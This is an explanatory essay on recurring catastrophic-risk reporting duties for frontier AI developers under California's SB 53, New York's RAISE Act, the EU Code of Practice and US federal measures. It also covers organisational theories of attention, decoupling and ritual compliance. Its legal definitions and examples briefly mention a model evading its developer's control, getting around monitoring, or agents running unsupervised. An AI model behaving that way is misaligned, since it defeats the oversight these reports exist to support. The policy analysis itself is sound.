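# Mandatory recurring risk reports and the attention AI developers give to catastrophic risk

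## What recurring risk reports are and which ones AI developers must produce

A recurring risk report is a written assessment of an organisation's risks that is due at fixed intervals, even if nothing has happened. Banks and insurers must submit such reports to their supervisors, and intelligence agencies have long written regular digests for heads of state. In 2025, legislators and regulators in California, New York and the European Union began to ask for something similar from companies that build the most capable AI models, which the industry calls "frontier models". These reports cover catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

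A recurring reporting duty might help in two ways. It could give the recipient information it would otherwise have to seek out, and it could make the author keep somebody working on the subject even in a quiet year. The duty might also become a formality, with staff copying last quarter's text, changing the date and sending it to an office where nobody reads it. Which happens depends partly on how people and organisations behave and partly on what the law requires, which is less than a short summary of the legal texts would suggest.

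### What counts as a recurring report

A developer produces an event report in response to an incident or a new product, not on a fixed schedule. For example, California requires a developer to tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The system card (or model card), in which a developer describes a new model and its safety tests, is also an event report, because its date depends on the launch. If a company launches a model every two months, its system cards come out often enough to differ little from recurring reports. But if the company stops launching models and keeps using a stronger one in-house, no system card comes out for that model.

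In an audit, by contrast, an outsider checks the organisation's work against some standard, perhaps every year, but the organisation need not think anything through afresh. One version of a California bill, which appears in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have made large AI developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they had followed their own safety protocols. Legislators removed the audit requirement before they passed the bill.

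Some recurring filings are not really risk reports. From 2027, New York will require large developers to renew a "disclosure statement" every two years, but the statement covers company names, addresses, major owners and contact people.

Six features describe any duty to report: who writes the report, who receives it, how often it is due, what it must contain, who else may see it, and what happens if the author lies or fails to report. Two duties that sound nearly the same can differ on several of these features, and the differences matter most when the author would rather not report.

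### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025. Its main duties took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The most demanding ones apply to "large frontier developers". The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), defines such a developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

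The act's definition of catastrophic risk sets the outer limit of everything a developer has to report. It covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

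- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The act excludes risks from information that is already public in similar form, from lawful federal activity, and from other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share prices does not count as damage. As worded, the definition also seems to miss a billion-dollar attack in which a hacker closely directs a model, because a human is supervising. It also seems to miss damage that builds up over thousands of small incidents.

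SB 53 imposes two recurring duties. The more visible one concerns the frontier AI framework, a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased models and the risks of internal use. It must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that reviews its framework and changes nothing does not have to report the review to anyone.

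The other duty comes closer to a recurring risk report. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its in-house use of frontier models. The developer may choose "another reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing. The act does not define "reasonable," require the office to approve the schedule, or set a minimum length or form for the summary. The office has opened a portal for these filings, and its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* lists them beside incident reports.

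It makes sense to require reports on internal use at regular intervals, because the act's event-based duties mostly don't cover it. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report, including a summary of its risk assessments, only when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. A company could therefore use a model in its own research for a year without owing that report. Unless something goes badly wrong in that time, the periodic summary is the only filing that would inform the state of the risk. Yet the National Law Review's July 2026 overview of obligations already in force does not mention these summaries.

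An earlier version of SB 53 would have required AI developers to publicly disclose their internal-use assessments. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis from the last week of the bill's passage, lists the concessions that sponsors made to opponents. One replaced this public disclosure with confidential summaries, and another cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

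The summaries are almost completely confidential. The office must limit access to staff with "a specific need to know", and the state's public records law does not apply to the summaries. Under the codified section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the office "shall review" incident reports from developers, but no similar sentence requires it to review the summaries. State officials may pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the summaries are not on that list. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly overview, which covers only incidents. State officials could therefore file a summary without reviewing it and still comply with the law.

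A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to transmit a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or fails to comply with its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The ban on false statements has no exception for confidential filings, so on a plain reading it covers the summaries. It does exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

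SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous channel through which their risk staff can report dangers or violations, and to share those disclosures and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The content depends on someone having reported a problem, so these are event reports delivered on a schedule. They do reach people who can change what the company does, though it is unclear whether the summaries do.

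### Whether SB 53 obliges a developer to assess anything

The quarterly clause applies to "any assessment". Read alone, it requires a developer to send a summary only if it has assessed its internal use. The act does not require a nil return, a short statement that there is nothing to report, which many reporting regimes use to catch authors who have stopped looking. The clause's effect therefore depends largely on whether another clause requires the developer to make an assessment.

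The best candidate for a duty to assess risk is the tenth item on the list of framework topics, "assessing and managing catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use" of frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also "implement" and "comply with" its framework. The act defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, so a document with no assessment in it would arguably not be a framework. The fourth item also requires the developer to describe how it reviews assessments when it decides to use a model "extensively internally", which makes little sense if no assessments exist.

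However, the act only requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic. Under the Assembly committee's loose reading of that language, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and control catastrophic risks. Because of the word "whether", a developer could explain that it does not do so. The committee's analysis does not bind courts, but they could well consult it.

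The indirect reading seems stronger. A large developer must have some protocol for assessing internal use and must follow it, but the act lets the developer decide how often and how deeply to assess. Suppose one company commits in its framework to assess internal use whenever a new model crosses a capability threshold. In a quarter when no model crosses it, the company can make no assessment and send no summary without breaking any rule. If a rival commits to a new assessment every quarter and skips one, it has failed to comply with its own framework and may owe up to $1 million. The more ambitious commitment carries more legal risk, which gives developers a reason to commit to less. The main counterweight is publicity, since a developer that weakens its framework must publish the change and justify it.

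On this reading, SB 53's quarterly duty meets the definition of a recurring risk report only for developers who have already promised to assess their internal use on a schedule. For other developers, it works more like an event report, and they choose which events count.

### New York's RAISE Act

An amendment replaced the entire original article of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with one that is nearly a copy of California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to both the amending bill (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) and the state's code listing (New York State Senate, *Responsible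 AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026).

The definition of catastrophic risk, the computing and revenue thresholds, the ten framework topics and the yearly review all match California's. Both texts also use the phrase "any assessment", which leaves it unclear whether a developer must assess anything. The differences are mostly in who receives the summaries and what that recipient can do.

The summaries go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the agency that supervises New York's banks and insurers. A developer that wants to depart from the three-month schedule must request another one and get the office's agreement, whereas under California's SB 53 it only has to announce its choice. The office may pass the summaries to other government bodies. Its own yearly report, due from 2028, may include any information it "deems relevant to frontier model safety", which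 could include general lessons from the summaries. Large developers will pay the office's running costs in proportionate shares, while SB 53 has no such levy. The New York law therefore creates paid staff whose job is to administer it, though it doesn't oblige anyone to read the summaries closely.

New York's requirements are also slightly stricter. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. Perhaps more importantly, the office can write rules, and the act expressly lets it consider additional reporting requirements. It might use that power to require developers to file even when they have nothing to report, or to set minimum content for each summary, without going back to the legislature. California would probably need a new bill to make the same change.

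The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and again only the attorney general can sue. This suits a recurring duty, because a developer that ignores one quarter's deadline faces triple the maximum fine if it ignores the next. The summaries are exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law, although the drafting is untidy, because the exemption refers to summaries under section 1421 while the duty to send them is in section 1422.

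### The EU Code of Practice

In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" to assess and mitigate those risks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Most of the leading developers signed at least this chapter. Meta refused, so it has to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

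The Act's obligations for these models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them with fines began a year later. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Like the American laws, the Code starts with a framework. A signatory must give the Commission's AI Office unredacted access to its framework and assess the framework at least every twelve months, or sooner if the company has reason to think it no longer works. The assessment must cover whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has adhered to it. California's yearly review does not have to cover adherence.

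The second document is the Safety and Security Model Report, which a signatory sends to the AI Office when it places a model on the market. The report describes the model, sets out how the company identified and analysed its systemic risks, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The model's release triggers this first report, but the Code also requires a signatory to send an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. Each of these updates must be based on a full round of risk assessment, so a signatory cannot just forward existing documents.

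The exceptions to the six-monthly update are wide. A signatory can skip it if the model's capabilities, its tendencies and the tools it can use have not changed since the last report, if a more capable model will reach the market within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe as, or safer than, one the signatory has already assessed. At the pace of releases in 2026, a leading developer might well replace its best model within six months, and the new model's own report would then take the place of the update. The six-month deadline matters most for a company that leaves a strong model on the market and keeps modifying it. It is least relevant to internal use, because the duty starts only when a model is placed on the market. In this respect the European and American duties nearly complement each other.

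Developers publish summarised versions of the framework and the Model Reports, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The Code itself carries no penalty, but the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information in response to a request. For a company with billions in revenue, the maximum fine is far larger than California's $1 million.

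### The US federal government

No federal law requires AI developers to produce a recurring risk report, though the Biden administration came fairly close to creating such a requirement. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to collect information from frontier developers, and in September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to do it. Companies would have had to notify the bureau every quarter of any training run above 10²⁶ operations, and any very large computing cluster, that they had under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent them questions about safety tests and security, with 30 days to answer. A company that had reported once would have had to keep filing for a time, even if only to affirm that it had no relevant activities, which SB 53 does not require.

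President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now marks the order as defunct. The revocation removed the instruction behind the proposed rule, and no final rule appears to have followed.

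Federal policy then partly reversed on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary, event-based government review of some frontier models before release. The review's working rules are hard to judge from outside. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, described an August meeting where officials and the main developers tried to end the confusion over how the government regulates frontier models.

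The most relevant federal document is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI). Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

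- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they identify.

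The fourth layer is a kind of reporting duty, and its choice of recipient is better than California's in one way, because a board committee can order the company to change course. The other features are weak or missing. The published accounts of the accord mention no penalty, no duty to publish anything and no reporting interval, so a committee that heard from its auditors once in three years would arguably satisfy it. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start". Trump also told reporters that he might set up a 10-person board to police AI safety but named no members, according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026).

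*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the White House "SI Force" gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It is unclear whether any statute backs that deadline.

Members of Congress have proposed many bills, but none has become law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and "ongoing assessments" of catastrophic risk. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) counted eleven AI bills that committees had approved over the summer, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September. In November, three House members outlined a broader bill (Office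 of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It has since become a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues group it with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

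These bills matter for the state duties because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would have overridden state AI laws, quite possibly including the one behind the only quarterly risk filing now in force. None of the three bills under consideration in December would override stronger state laws. For now, an American developer's recurring duties therefore come from the states and from its own commitments, such as the policy under which Anthropic publishes periodic Risk Reports.

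### The duties side by side

The table leaves out incident reports and launch documents, which aren't produced on a regular schedule. The developer writes the report in every row except the accord's.

| Duty | Recipient | Interval | Required content | Secrecy | Maximum penalty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: framework review | Public, if the framework changes | Yearly | Approach to ten topics | Public, with redactions | $1m per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
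| SB 53: internal-use summaries | Office of Emergency Services | Three months, or a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Summary of "any assessment" | Confidential | $1m per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE: framework review | Public, if the framework changes | Yearly | The same ten topics, "in detail" | Public, with redactions | $1m, then $3m | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| RAISE: internal-use summaries | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Three months, or a schedule the office accepts | Summary of "any assessment" | Confidential; the office may share with other agencies | $1m, then $3m | Starts 1 January 2027 |
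| EU Code: framework assessment | AI Office | Yearly, or sooner if needed | Adequacy of the framework and adherence to it | Public summary of the framework where necessary | 3% of turnover or €15m, under the AI Act | Applies to signatories; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU Code: Model Report update | AI Office | Six months, with exceptions | Fresh risk assessment and reasons for accepting the risk | Public summary where necessary | 3% of turnover or €15m, under the AI Act | Applies to signatories; fines possible since August 2026 |
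| Proposed federal rule of 2024 | Bureau of Industry and Security | Quarterly | Large training runs and clusters, then answers on safety and security | Confidential | Not applicable | Never in force |
| White House accord: reports from control teams and auditors | Committee of the company's board | None stated | Whether controls work and staff fix problems | No duty to publish | None | Voluntary; signed 29 September 2026 |

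## Why a reporting duty might hold attention, and why it might become ritual

The state laws largely let developers decide how often and how deeply to assess risk, so whether a quarterly summary reflects thinking done throughout the quarter depends mostly on what happens inside the company. Organisation theorists and economists have studied similar questions for decades, though rarely in the context of risk reports, and their theories make opposite predictions.

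### How procedures direct attention

The case for the duty starts from the fact that managers cannot think about everything. Ocasio (1997), in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, built a theory of company behaviour on that fact, reviving an idea that Herbert Simon had put forward in 1947. Ocasio defines attention broadly. It covers noticing something, interpreting it and then spending time and effort on it. People in a firm can attend to "issues", which are problems, opportunities and threats, and to "answers", which are the proposals, routines and projects they have for dealing with them. The argument has three steps:

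1. What decision-makers do depends on which issues and answers they focus on.
2. What they focus on depends on the situation they are in.
3. That situation depends on how the firm's rules, resources and relationships distribute issues, answers and people among particular meetings, procedures and communications.

For the second step, Ocasio relies on field experiments about littering by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues. People littered less in clean places than in dirty ones. They also littered less after watching somebody else drop litter in an otherwise clean place, although imitation would predict the opposite. Apparently the offence reminded them of the norm. Littering in a parking garage is very different from making decisions in a boardroom, but the case for reporting requires only the modest claim that the same person with the same values will act differently depending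 on what the situation brings to mind.

Reports come in at the third step. Ocasio lists quarterly and annual reports, along with meetings and budget requests, among the "channels" through which a firm directs attention. A channel's place, timing and procedure affect which issues come up. For example, a committee that meets in a factory is more likely to talk about production than one that meets at headquarters. A recurring report has a deadline, a set of headings and usually somebody who must sign it. Suppose a safety researcher suspects in March that a model could get around its monitoring. With no report due, the company will probably put the suspicion aside each week to work on the next product launch. But if a report is due in April and has a heading for evasion of control, somebody has to write something under that heading.

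However, a channel directs the attention of only those who take part in it. SB 53, for example, does not require the chief executive to see a quarterly summary. Ocasio distinguishes "decision-makers", who take part in a channel, from "players", who have enough influence to shape what others decide. For example, a chief executive can influence the board's pay committee without attending its meetings. If a company's risk analysts write the report but have no such influence, the duty could hold their attention for years without changing what anyone else attends to.

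The theory also doesn't predict that a reporting duty will succeed. Ocasio considers it a strength that the model can explain both why some firms adapt and why others don't, but concedes that its mechanisms are general and abstract. Because the theory fits either outcome, it is mainly useful for working out what to examine.

### Four ways a report can move attention

Ocasio does not discuss risk reports, but the theory suggests four ways a report could work: gathering, anticipation, staffing and response. A report could succeed in one of these ways and fail in the other three.

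The simplest way a reporting duty might hold attention is by making someone gather the evidence. A frontier developer's evidence about catastrophic risk is spread across teams. Evaluators know how a model scored on tests for dangerous capabilities, security staff know who could copy it, and engineers know what it is allowed to do without approval. An author with a deadline has to ask them. If this is happening, requests should go out to several teams before each deadline, and the answers should occasionally include a fact that surprises people inside the company. If the author can finish the report from last quarter's file without contacting anyone, no new evidence is being gathered.

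Anticipating a report can direct staff's attention before the report exists. Ocasio borrows from cognitive psychology the idea that people who attend to something before it arrives, which is called preparatory attention, perceive it faster and more accurately. An engineer who expects to explain in April why AI agents run without human review might turn review on in February. If anticipation has this effect, staff would change some choices between reports, or at least write down reasons for them. Strictly, staff only need to believe that someone may read the report, but that belief is hard to keep up if nobody ever writes back. Psychologists' experiments on accountability test the effect more directly, and Holden Karnofsky's account from inside Anthropic offers some testimony from an AI developer.

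A reporting duty can also keep risk analysts employed. Ocasio points out that specialised posts let their holders focus on certain problems and ignore others. A company that owes a filing every three months has a reason to keep someone who can write it, even in a year when nothing goes wrong and the finance department wants savings. Budgets and timesheets would show whether risk posts survive quiet years and whether the analysts still work on risk two weeks before a launch. Staffing depends less on the quality of the report than the other three do, since even a dull report can keep someone employed who notices something important the next year. But the company could also give the post to someone who only formats the report.

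Response means that the recipient acts on the report, for example by asking a question, demanding another test or delaying a deployment. Ocasio notes that an executive committee can adopt a strategic plan that the firm never carries out, because carrying it out takes many further decisions. Minutes recording only that the board "noted" the report are therefore weak evidence of response. A decision is much better evidence if an identifiable person made it after the report and would plausibly have decided differently without it.

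These effects probably depend on each other. If the recipient never responds, anticipation would probably fade first, as people learn that nobody will ask them to explain themselves. Gathering might fade next, once the report's writers notice that they can reuse old facts. Staffing could last longest, because the law requires the report even if nobody reads it.

### Documents that are useful unread

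Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, offer a sociological explanation for why an organisation might go on producing such a document. They asked why organisations have so many offices, programmes and procedures with little visible connection to their work. They argued that organisations adopt formal structures partly because laws, professions and public opinion have made them expected of a responsible organisation, and not only to coordinate work, which was the usual explanation. A company looks prudent if it has a safety department and negligent if it doesn't, more or less regardless of what the department does.

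One of their examples closely resembles a risk report. Firms hire economists to produce statistical analyses that help justify the firm's plans to investors, "though no one may read, understand, or believe them". If the plan fails, managers can point to the analysis to show they followed a prudent procedure. A developer could use a file of quarterly summaries in the same way after a disaster. A thick file would presumably also help it claim SB 53's good-faith exemption.

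Comparing an organisation's formal structure closely with its work would produce a record of every place where practice departs from policy, and the organisation would lose the respectability it wanted from the structure. So organisations let the work diverge from the structure, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers delegate to professionals and don't look too closely. They state goals vaguely and count activity instead of results ("Hospitals treat, not cure, patients"). People inside assume their colleagues are doing their jobs. Boards, accrediting bodies and government agencies do much the same from outside, often accepting credentials and vague goals at face value because doing so is more stable than inspecting.

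Meyer and Rowan expect more ceremony where outsiders find it hard to judge an organisation's output. It's much harder, for example, to tell whether a school educates than whether a car works. By that logic, an assessment of catastrophic risk should be an extreme case. If an author concludes that the risk is low and no catastrophe follows, an outsider learns very little about the assessment's quality, because a catastrophe was unlikely in any one quarter even if the author was wrong.

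This argument was illustrated with examples but still needed testing. Westphal and Zajac, in *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, followed large US corporations over six years when outsiders were pressing them to show control over their managers. Many adopted programmes to buy back their own shares, but some of these programmes remained largely symbolic. If companies can decouple policy from practice with share purchases, which are easy to count, they should find it easier still with risk analysis, which is hard to check.

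A company's reports can stop matching its practice even if nobody is cynical. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, conducted 359 interviews about 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. When a firm's responses arose locally, without coordination across the company, the gap could be deliberate or could emerge without anyone planning it. At an AI developer, for example, the policy team might describe how staff approve internal use, and the research team might then change the approval process in a busy week without telling the policy team.

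Outside checks may not catch reporting that has become ritual. Michael Power argues in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997) that auditors tend to examine an organisation's system of controls instead of the work underneath. SB 53 encourages something similar because the test is whether a developer complied with its own framework. A developer can do so even if the framework misses the danger.

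*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of failure. The first is a gap between policy and practice, as when a company promises an assessment and skips it. The second is a gap between means and ends, in which the company carries out every assessment on time and in good faith, but the assessments do little to reduce the risk. Bromley and Powell argue that the second kind is now more common and more consequential. *Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) calls the first symbolic adoption and the second symbolic implementation. An example of symbolic implementation would be a developer that tests every quarter whether its model gives dangerous answers about biology in a chat window, when the real danger comes from agents that can order materials and run for days.

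A gap between means and ends is most likely where people can't easily see whether a procedure achieves its purpose. Bromley and Powell expect this gap to leave organisations with more complicated internal structures, constant reforms and fewer resources for their core goals. The loss of resources is the most serious of these for AI developers, because few people can assess catastrophic risk well, and every hour they spend on a useless procedure leaves less time for useful ones.

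### Effort moves to whatever the overseer can measure

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) formalised this worry in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They considered what happens when an employer (the principal) wants a worker (the agent) to do several things but can measure only some of them. Their running example is a school that pays teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of what is on the test.

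In the simplest version the agent splits effort between a measured task, t₁, and an unmeasured one, t₂. The cost to the agent depends only on the total, C(t₁ + t₂). The principal pays a bonus of α for each unit of t₁, so the agent chooses the split that maximises

α·t₁ − C(t₁ + t₂).

Moving an hour from t₂ to t₁ takes no extra effort and earns the agent α, so t₂ falls to zero with any bonus above zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like their jobs up to a point, so the agent still does some work with no bonus. The agent is then happy to divide the effort however the principal asks. If the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract is a flat wage. The standard explanation for weak incentives had been that agents dislike financial risk, but this result holds even if the agent doesn't mind it. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the result to explain why homeowners rarely pay builders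 a bonus for finishing on time, since the builder might hurry and neglect details that the contract cannot specify.

A developer preparing a risk report has to divide its effort between producing a punctual, complete and legally safe document and looking for dangers nobody has thought of. A regulator can tell when a report is late or missing a section, but not when the developer has failed to think of a danger. In a Nobel lecture, Holmstrom (2018) gave the bank Wells Fargo as a case of strong but misaligned incentives, where some managers sold phony accounts to increase their bonuses. The equivalent for a risk report is less dramatic, perhaps a well-formatted annex on a risk that was never serious.

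The analogy is limited because the model is about pay, whereas a reporting law penalizes a missing document and doesn't reward extra pages. The pressure on t₁ therefore mostly stops once a passable document exists, and the staff can then go back to thinking. If so, the damage is roughly the time it takes to produce that document. The penalty for misleading statements, however, gives lawyers a reason to delete any sentence specific enough to turn out wrong, and those are usually the sentences that would have informed the recipient.

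### Replies to the case against

The multitask argument depends on the two tasks competing, and they might not. In a more general version of the model, the formula for the best bonus has the numerator

B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂,

where B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the principal of a little more effort on each task, C₁₂ is the effect of more t₁ on the marginal cost of t₂, and C₂₂ is how fast the marginal cost of t₂ rises as the agent does more of it. If C₁₂ is positive, work on the measured task makes the unmeasured task harder to fit in, and the best bonus shrinks. If C₁₂ is negative, doing one makes the other easier, and rewarding the measured task helps both.

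The effect of a reporting duty depends heavily on whether writing the report helps people think about risk or distracts them from it. An analyst who has to explain, step by step, why a model could not escape its controls may well find a missing step, but probably won't find it by filling in a template. The same report can include both kinds of writing, so it matters what the law or the company requires under each heading.

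Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the jobs, so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. A compliance officer could handle dates and headings so that the analysts don't have to. But this could easily lead to decoupling, since the compliance officer's document can stop reflecting what the analysts know. The division might work if the analysts had to approve the conclusions.

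Routine can also help. Ocasio contrasts a new driver, who has to think about every gear change, with an experienced one, who changes gear automatically. Standard text for the parts of a report that rarely change could likewise free the author to think about the parts that change more often. But an author might not find out for years that a description of security is outdated, whereas a driver in the wrong gear finds out within seconds.

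Meyer and Rowan themselves offer a reply, which is that people who take part in the ceremony also commit themselves "to making things work out backstage", and that the confidence the ceremony produces is "in no way fraudulent". They take no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall. One could easily go on to argue that a ceremonial commitment can later become real.

A developer might promise quarterly assessments only because its competitors have. It still needs someone to run them, and the people who apply for that job tend to care about the subject. The new hire can quote the company's own policy in an argument with a product manager. Employees, journalists and, under SB 53, the attorney general can quote it too. After a while, doing the assessments properly may be easier than repeatedly explaining why they are superficial, even if no executive has changed their mind.

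This seems plausible, but the same pressure could lead the company to weaken the promise, even if it has to justify the change in public. The argument also lacks a timescale. A ceremonial commitment to staff morale can take ten years to become sincere without much harm, but a company has to start taking its risk reports seriously before the risk materializes.

### What a recipient learns from "low": an invented example

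An example with invented numbers makes the difference between careful and ritual reporting easier to see. Suppose that before reading a developer's report, a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer's risk is high and a 90% chance that it is low. The report's author must conclude that the risk is either "low" or "high".

A careful author concludes "low" in 98% of cases where the risk really is low and in 30% of cases where it is high. Even careful people miss things, hence the 30%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the risk is high after a careful author has concluded "low" is

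(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.98) = 0.030 / 0.912 ≈ 3.3%.

An author who treats the report as a ritual concludes "low" in 95% of low-risk cases and 80% of high-risk cases. The same calculation then puts the probability of high risk, given a "low" conclusion, at 0.080 / 0.935, or about 8.6%.

| | Careful author | Ritual author |
|---|---|---|
| Concludes "low" when risk is low | 98% | 95% |
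| Concludes "low" when risk is high | 30% | 80% |
| Concludes "low" overall | 91.2% | 93.5% |
| Chance of high risk after "low" | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| Chance of high risk after "high" | 80% | 31% |

The careful report's conclusion cuts the regulator's 10% estimate by about two thirds, while the ritual report's conclusion barely changes it. It would take about seven ritual reports with independent errors to reassure the regulator as much as one careful report. Reports copied from last quarter's text don't have independent errors, so in practice seven of them might provide little more evidence than one.

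Suppose also that the regulator will step in only if the chance of high risk exceeds 50%. The word "high" from a careful author raises that chance to 80%, so the regulator acts, but the same word from a ritual author raises it only to 31%. A regulator who knows that the author writes by ritual will therefore do nothing whichever word is in the document, so reading it cannot change the decision.

A regulator who mistakes a ritual report for a careful one will put the chance of high risk at 3.3% when it should be 8.6%, and may move staff to another company as a result. The report's conclusion barely helps the regulator tell the two apart, because careful and ritual reports both conclude "low" more than 90% of the time.

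### How to recognise ritual reporting

The regulator therefore has to look at how the report was produced and what happened afterwards. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) similarly argues that researchers studying corporate social responsibility need to examine how companies' activities affect society and the environment, as well as whether companies carry them out. Delivering a risk report on time is poor evidence of whether the duty is holding a developer's attention or has become ritual. Five other signs are more useful, though each can have an innocent explanation.

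Unchanged text is the easiest sign of ritual to check, since anyone with two consecutive reports can compare them. Some repetition is reasonable because methods and definitions ought to stay fairly stable, but it is damning when the company has changed and the text hasn't. For example, an unchanged paragraph about monitoring is alarming if the developer let its agents run overnight without supervision that quarter.

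Reaching the same conclusion in every report is a weaker sign of ritual than it seems. In the invented example, if the risk really is low, a careful author would conclude "low" eight times in a row about 85% of the time, assuming independent errors. The reasons, doubts and estimates behind the conclusion are more revealing, because a careful author's should shift as evidence comes in, even if the conclusion stays the same.

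The authors' closeness to decisions also matters. Signs of it include whether they attend the meetings where staff approve a new internal use, and whether they learn of that use beforehand or afterwards. Some distance is healthy, because a person who runs the product has a reason to play down its dangers. But it is a warning sign if the author lacks access, as when a compliance officer or consultant learns what the company does from its own policy documents.

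Risk reports on fast-changing technology are hard to write clearly, so a careful reader should find something to query in several years of them. If the recipient never asks a question, it might be satisfied, but it is more likely not reading closely. When the reports are confidential, as under SB 53, outsiders can't see the correspondence, though an agency could publish the number of questions it asked without revealing their subjects.

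The strongest sign that reporting has become ritual is that nobody can name a decision the report changed. This test can err in both directions. A company can credit the report with decisions it would have made anyway, and an engineer who drops a risky plan because a report is due may never mention it. One quarter without a traceable decision therefore means very little. But if a developer has trained several new models, given them wider permissions and still cannot point to a single test, delay or restriction that began with a report, the reports have probably become ritual.

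## Histories of intelligence digests written for heads of state

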